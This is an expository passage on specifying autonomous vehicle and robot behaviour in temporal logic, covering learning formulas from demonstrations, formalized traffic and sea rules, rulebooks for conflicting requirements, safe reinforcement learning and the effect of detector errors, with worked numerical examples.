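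Suppose five demonstrations show a robot collecting a parcel in A and taking it to B. A robot moving at random reaches B in 20% of runs, and visits A and then B in 2%. "Eventually B" scores 5⁵, or 3,125, and "A, then B" scores 50⁵, about 312 million. The program chooses the second formula, since a person who only wanted to reach B would be unlikely to pass through A by accident in all five demonstrations.

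The method tolerates a bad demonstration. If a share f of the demonstrations satisfies the formula, each one that satisfies it multiplies the score by f/q, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by (1 − f)/(1 − q). If one of the five demonstrations skips A, "A, then B" still scores about 522,000, far above 3,125.

But the same preference for unlikely patterns can add demonstrators' habits to the formula. Suppose all five demonstrators happened to use the north door, and a quarter of random runs that complete the task also use it. Adding "through the north door" then raises the formula's score by a factor of 4⁵, or 1,024. The program needs more varied demonstrations or a preference for simpler formulas to distinguish a requirement from a coincidence.

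Rare hazards cause the opposite problem. If random behaviour stays out of the stairwell in 90% of runs, five safe demonstrations favour "never enter O" over no rule at all by a factor of only 1.7. Reaching a factor of 100 takes 44 demonstrations, or about 4,600 if random behaviour meets the hazard only once in a thousand runs. Demonstrations therefore provide the least evidence for safety rules about rare events, which are the rules people most need to write down.

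*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) continues this line of work with LTL on finite traces.

Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) start with the formulas and use demonstrations to build the reward. The designer writes STL rules, and the program ranks imperfect demonstrations by their robustness. It rewards the states along a demonstration that satisfies the rules, with the reward rising towards the end, and penalizes the states where a demonstration breaks a rule. A few imperfect demonstrations can give the learner guidance at every step. However, the ranking is only as good as the rules. With the pedestrian formula, a demonstration in which the car hit someone and then stopped would still count as a good one.

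### Comfort, speed and taste

Some wishes have no natural threshold. A passenger may want a ride that is both smooth and quick, and asking which of two rides they prefer is easier than asking what braking limit they want.

Suppose a program scores each ride by its duration in seconds plus a weight w times its hardest braking in m/s², with lower scores being better. A passenger prefers a 60-second ride with braking of 2 to a 50-second ride with braking of 4. So 60 + 2w is less than 50 + 4w, and w must be above 5. The passenger also prefers the 50-second ride to a 66-second ride with braking of 2, so w must be below 8. These two answers put w between 5 and 8. Real answers are less consistent, so programs usually estimate the w that makes the observed choices most likely.

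The same approach can set weights inside an STL formula by multiplying the robustness of each part by a positive number. These weights can't turn a violation into a success, because they don't change the sign of any part's robustness, and the smallest value is positive exactly when all of them are. But in a sum of rewards, learned weights can let a high reward for one goal make up for violating another. For example, if a passenger always chooses the faster ride, the car could learn to keep less distance from cyclists, so designers should keep safety rules outside the sum.

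*Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (Grover, Gupta and Křetínský, 2026) argues that robustness is too crude to capture preferences, even after rescaling. Being 40 cm off the usual path is close to an accident in a narrow passage with a 50 cm margin, but normal in a wide corridor. An STL formula can express this difference only by dividing space and time into many boxes with separate thresholds, which makes the formula long and hard to read.

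Their logic instead uses whole paths as its basic elements. Each path has an average position and a spread at every moment, which a program can calculate directly from demonstrations. If the standard deviation of people's positions is 10 cm in the narrow part of a corridor and 40 cm in the wide part, a deviation of 40 cm is four standard deviations in the narrow part and one in the wide part. The formula then combines paths, as in "follow the middle of the corridor until an obstacle is near, then pass it on the left or the right".

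If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight through it, so the program has to separate the two groups before averaging. The spread reflects what people usually do, which may not be what they would approve of. If most drivers in the demonstrations pass cyclists too closely, that distance will become the preferred one in the learned path.

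## Traffic rules, conflicting requirements and tests on real machines

Legislators have already written down much of what people want from cars and ships. But traffic laws leave out numbers that a formula needs, and two rules can require opposite actions at once.

### One sentence of law

Section 4 of the German road traffic regulations (StVO) generally requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a system that checks a language model's driving decisions, uses this rule as its running example. BGN, a German accident insurer, calls the wording vague and cites the rule of thumb "half the speedometer", which means 50 m at 100 km/h.

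Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned the sentence into a formula. They first restated it in more exact everyday language, so that lawyers could check it, and only then defined propositions and combined them. Slightly shortened, the result is

G ((same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0,3] cut-in starts) ⇒ safe distance).

The formula O[0,3] φ, where O means "once", holds if φ was true at some moment in the last 3 seconds. So the car must keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane that didn't start cutting in during the last 3 seconds.

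They define the safe distance as

d = v²/(2a) − v_p²/(2a_p) + v·t,

where v is the car's speed, a its hardest braking and t its reaction time, and v_p and a_p are the speed and hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. The first term is the car's own braking distance, the second is the other vehicle's, and the third is how far the car travels before it reacts. They assume that the vehicle ahead can brake harder. The gap is then smallest either at the start or once both have stopped, so comparing stopping distances is enough.

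The law doesn't specify any of these numbers. Maierhofer and colleagues chose a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, braking of 10 m/s² for the car and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead, and 3 seconds to restore the gap after a cut-in. If both vehicles travel at 130 km/h, these values require a gap of 65.2 − 62.1 + 10.8 = 13.9 m, but other choices give very different distances.

| How the gap is set | Gap at 130 km/h |
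|---|---|
| formula with the published values | 13.9 m |
| formula, but the car brakes at only 8 m/s² | 30.2 m |
| formula, but the reaction takes 1 second | 39.2 m |
| Austrian minimum, 0.3 × speed in km/h | 39 m |
| half the speedometer | 65 m |

The Austrian minimum comes from a decision, published in the legal database JUSLINE, that treats the reaction distance as the least a driver must keep. Austria's general rule is close to the German one. According to oesterreich.gv.at's *Safety distance*, a gap of 7 to 14 m at 130 km/h is an offence that goes on the driver's record. A gap of 13.9 m could therefore satisfy the formula and still be an offence in Austria. The short reaction time is easier to defend for a computer than for a person, but the braking value is optimistic. BGN gives 80 m for an emergency stop from 100 km/h on a dry road with good tyres. If the driver's reaction takes 30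 m of that, the car brakes at about 7.7 m/s², not 10.

The 3 seconds allowed for restoring the gap after a cut-in are also a choice, since UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, sets no time. Its text, as reproduced by Lexploria, requires the car to restore the gap "at the next available opportunity", without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. Suppose a vehicle cuts in 5 m ahead and both are travelling at 130 km/h. Under the published values, the car can comply after 3 seconds by braking at about 0.6 m/s². With a 1-second reaction time in the formula, it has to brake at about 2 m/s², which is Maierhofer and colleagues' threshold for abrupt braking.

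The law also says "generally", while the formula says "always" and has only one exception.

### What human drivers do

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways. Only 63% always kept the safe distance, even with the lenient values. About 78% kept to the speed limits, and 37% obeyed every rule tested. A controller trained only to imitate these drivers would learn to follow too closely.

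Three rules had 100% compliance: no stopping, no U-turns or reversing, and forming an emergency lane in congestion. No such congestion occurred in the recordings, so the vehicles satisfied the last rule only vacuously.

The paper's definition of unnecessary braking also contains a slip of the kind discussed in the previous section. It has "implies" where it needs "and", so as printed, a car that isn't braking counts as braking unnecessarily. The program must have used the intended version, since 95% of vehicles passed.

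Researchers have since formalized rules for overtaking, lane changes, two-way roads and intersections. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) list this work in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, but note that only two of the earlier efforts drew on court decisions and lawyers' feedback. They also point out that a well-known alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), has no legal basis. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the RSS distance for a different purpose, to recognise dangerous situations for testing. The meaning of "safe distance" therefore depends on which of these papers a designer takes it from.

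### When no trajectory satisfies every rule

Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane and a cyclist is riding in the next one. The car must stay in its lane, keep 1.5 m from the cyclist, and not hold up traffic. The car has to cross the lane line to pass the van, but it holds up traffic if it waits.

If the designer joins these rules with "and", no trajectory satisfies the formula. Every policy then has a satisfaction probability of 0, so the expected reward for satisfying the formula is the same for careful driving as for a crash. Robustness still ranks the trajectories, but it uses each trajectory's worst margin across the rules, which means comparing metres with seconds.

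Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, assume that a vehicle may have to break some rules for a greater cause. In a rulebook, each rule has a score for how badly a trajectory violates it, and the rules have an order of importance. For example, in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car that strays 1 m over the lane divider can have a violation score of 1 m for "stay in lane". One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a more important rule on which it does better.

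Here are three manoeuvres for the car behind the van.

| Manoeuvre | Short of 1.5 m to the cyclist | Delay | Over the lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass at once | 0.3 m | 0 s | 1 m |
| let the cyclist go by, then pass | 0 m | 12 s | 1 m |
| stay behind until the van leaves | 0 m | 60 s | 0 m |

If the rulebook ranks the cyclist first, delay second and the lane third, the first rule excludes passing immediately. A 12-second delay satisfies the second rule better than a 60-second one, so the car lets the cyclist go by and then passes.

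A weighted sum can lead to a different choice. With penalties of 20 points per metre too close to the cyclist, 1 per second of delay and 5 per metre over the line, the manoeuvres score 11, 17 and 60, so the car passes at once. The weight on the cyclist's clearance has to be above 40 to change this. If a group of cyclists made the wait 45 seconds, it would have to be above 150. For any fixed weight, a long enough wait will outweigh a 0.3 m shortfall.

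Ranking requirements can also cause problems. If the designer ranks staying in the lane above avoiding delay, the car stays behind the van, permanently if the van has broken down. If clearance ranks strictly above delay, the car will wait an hour to gain one centimetre of clearance. Designers can avoid this by counting very small violations as zero, but they then have to choose a threshold.

Minimum-violation planning chooses the trajectory that breaks the rules least, and it can use either penalties or ranks. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) attaches a penalty to each rule, with four examples: avoid collisions, stay on the road, keep clear of other vehicles, and stay in the correct lane. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies strict ranks to STL rules. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) tries to combine the two approaches by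 turning a ranked rulebook into a single adjustable score that gradient methods can optimize.

### Who sets the priorities

Courts often set priorities only after something has gone wrong. The second sentence of the German following-distance rule forbids drivers to brake hard without a compelling reason. AG Pfaffenhofen (2022), a local court in Bavaria, held that protecting a fox was not a compelling reason, because the reason must protect something worth at least as much as the people and property that the rule protects.

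In the formula of Maierhofer and colleagues, any braking harder than 2 m/s² also counts as unnecessary when there is no vehicle ahead, even if the car is braking for the fox. The same would be true for a child on the road, because the definition covers only other vehicles. This omission is easy to overlook on a motorway, where nobody should be walking.

At sea, the rules themselves can conflict. The international collision regulations (COLREGs) cover encounters between two vessels, where one must usually "give way" by turning and the other must "stand on" by keeping its course and speed. In *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) describe a vessel that has to hold its course for a ship overtaking it and turn to starboard for another crossing its path. The regulations put avoiding a collision above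 both duties but don't rank the two duties against each other.

Lercher and colleagues leave that question open in their formal version too. Their ranking puts avoiding collision first and treats giving way and standing on as incomparable, so a plan that breaks only one is neither better nor worse than a plan that breaks only the other. If a collision is unavoidable, they score it by the relative speed of the vessels. A regulator can later add a priority, such as putting giving way above standing on, as many existing systems do. In the three-vessel example, the vessel would then turn.

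A manufacturer can also add its own priorities, as long as they don't contradict the legal ones. Lercher and colleagues prove that such additions can only remove equilibria, which are sets of plans in which no vessel can improve its outcome by changing only its own plan. The manufacturer's preferences can therefore only select among the legally acceptable outcomes. With a weighted sum, by contrast, changing one weight can move the vessel to a plan that the regulator never considered acceptable.

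They tested this on seven simulated encounters with two to four vessels, without any learning. Each vessel chose a complete route in advance from a fixed list. For every chosen outcome, they could show that each broken rule either was impossible to keep with the available routes or conflicted with a rule of higher or incomparable priority. The test didn't cover changes of plan during an encounter, which real crews make.

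### Training on road and sea rules

*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) has the clearest result for a learned policy. Its method builds sea rules, written in temporal logic, into the learning process so that the vessel is guaranteed to comply. In simulations of critical encounters, the vessel never broke the formalized rules or collided, during or after training, and it reached its goal at a high rate. Vessels controlled by ordinary reinforcement learning, or by a version informed of the rules, broke rules and collided frequently, even after training. As with a shield, the guarantee covers the rules as formalized and the simulated motion of the vessels.

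In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) choose training situations by falsification, the search for violations described earlier. Recorded traffic contains few hard cases, so they train the policy on encounters in which it violates an STL version of the sea rules. They report more consistent compliance in simulations with two vessels. The search can only find weaknesses that the simulator can produce.

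*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) addresses the short horizon of motion planners for cars. Suppose a car is overtaking a long truck and a no-overtaking sign stands ahead. A planner that looks 2 seconds ahead may detect the sign too late to return to the right lane. Huang and colleagues keep the planner, which proposes feasible trajectories, and train a critic to predict the future robustness of the traffic rules. The planner then picks trajectories that the critic rates highly.

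The test added a no-overtaking sign to each of 100 scenarios from highD. With the sign at 300 m, the plain robustness score started to fall at 250 m and the critic's rating at about 230 m. The critic's rating fell earlier in the left lane, where the car has further to move. However, the plain score responded only to signs within 50 m, while the critic received the distance to signs up to 100 m away. Some of the earlier warning may come from that difference rather than from learning.

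Huang and colleagues rank their rules in this order: keeping a safe distance, obeying the no-overtaking sign, and not driving faster than traffic to the left. But they trained a separate critic for each rule, and combining the critics requires weights, so the training doesn't enforce the ranking. The critic's rating also fell near the destination because few steps remained to collect reward, so they had to add a reward for progress. They show training curves and maps of the critic's ratings but no violation rates, so it's unclear how many violations the method prevents.

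Other work uses driving simulators. Bienhoff (2020), in *Formal Language Constraints in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Vehicles*, used small automata to penalize a car in the CARLA simulator for steering the wrong way in a turn or weaving in its lane. The car collided less often than the same agent without the automata and completed about as many trips. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues applied their handwritten reward machines to a simpler highway simulator, where a formula detects speeds above 25 and the machine withholds the reward for speed when the car is close to a collision.

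None of these experiments put a trained policy on a public road or at sea, so they provide no violation or crash rate for real traffic. The hardware tests described earlier, with a small wheeled robot and robot arms, show that such policies can run on real machines, but those tests took place in controlled settings where a failure could do little harm.

### When the detector is wrong

A simulator gives the program the position of every pedestrian, but a real car relies on a detector that makes errors. Engineers usually summarise these errors in a confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector reports each class for each true class. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to use this table to compute the probability that the car satisfies an LTL formula. The computation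 uses a Markov chain, a model with transition probabilities but no choices, which combines the controller with the detector's random errors.

The controller matters as much as the detector. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a pedestrian 40 m away. The car can brake at 8 m/s² and processes ten images a second, and its detector misses the pedestrian in 40% of images, independently each time.

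One controller brakes from the first detection until the car stops. The car needs 25 m to stop, so a detection in any of the first eight images is early enough. The chance of missing all eight is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%.

A second controller brakes only while the pedestrian is detected in the current image and holds its speed otherwise. Missed detections now add about 17 m to the stopping distance on average, but the car has only 15 m to spare. It hits the pedestrian in about 60% of runs, even though the confusion matrix is the same as for the first controller.

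If the car brakes at the first detection, one false alarm makes it stop for nothing. Engineers can require several detections first. Requiring three raises the chance that the car has not started braking for a pedestrian after the first eight images from 0.07% to about 5%.

One can also start from a required safety level and calculate how accurate the detector must be. *Pacti* (2023) presents software that derives bounds on the confusion matrix from a desired satisfaction probability. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives an aviation example in which a system has to recognise a certain type of sign while an aircraft taxies. The system is required to miss the sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations on average. If the car had to meet the same limit, its detector could miss the pedestrian in at most about 34% of images when one detection is enough,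 and about 14% when the car waits for three detections.

These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. If the detector misses a pedestrian because of a dark coat, it will probably miss them in the next image too. In the extreme case where it always misses 40% of pedestrians and never misses the rest, both controllers fail 40% of the time. An ordinary confusion matrix is the same whether or not the errors are independent.

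It also gives every error the same weight, although overlooking someone far from the road matters less than overlooking someone in front of the car. *Task-Relevant Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* therefore counts errors according to whether they affect the controller and the specification, which gives less pessimistic estimates. The test used PointPillars, an existing detector, on the nuScenes driving dataset, and compared the predicted probabilities with simulations. A related paper in the same repository also separates errors by distance, and reports that the best choice of detector depends significantly on the planner and controller.

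Some errors involve numerical estimates rather than classes, such as the speed of the vehicle ahead, which the safe-distance formula needs. If the car overestimates that speed by 2 m/s at 130 km/h, the calculated safe distance falls from 13.9 m to 6.9 m. The monitor then reports compliance at about half the proper distance.

### From the simulator to the machine

Even with perfect labels, a policy can satisfy its formula in the simulator and violate it on the machine. Suppose a car earns reward for short trips and for stopping before a line. Training will favour braking as late as possible, and the finished policy might brake from 20 m/s to a stop 0.1 m before the line. If the real brakes respond a tenth of a second later than the simulated ones, the car travels 2 m further and stops 1.9 m past the line. If they respond on time but are 5% weaker, it stops 1.2 m past the line.

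Designers could detect this problem from the robustness of 0.1 m, but not from a satisfaction rate of 100% in simulation. They can ask for a margin in the formula, such as stopping at least 3 m before the line. They can also randomly vary the brake delay and strength during training, so that relying on one exact value fails often enough for the controller to learn a safer policy. With either method, they have to guess how much the real machine will differ from the simulated one.

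The SAFE-SMART robot behaved differently than in simulation, even in a small enclosure. The arm that reached into a storage cabinet had an exact simulated copy of its surroundings. Nobody can build such a copy of a street, where the surface changes with the weather and other drivers react to the car. The recorded traffic in highD can't react, so no driver brakes in response when a car forces its way into a gap.
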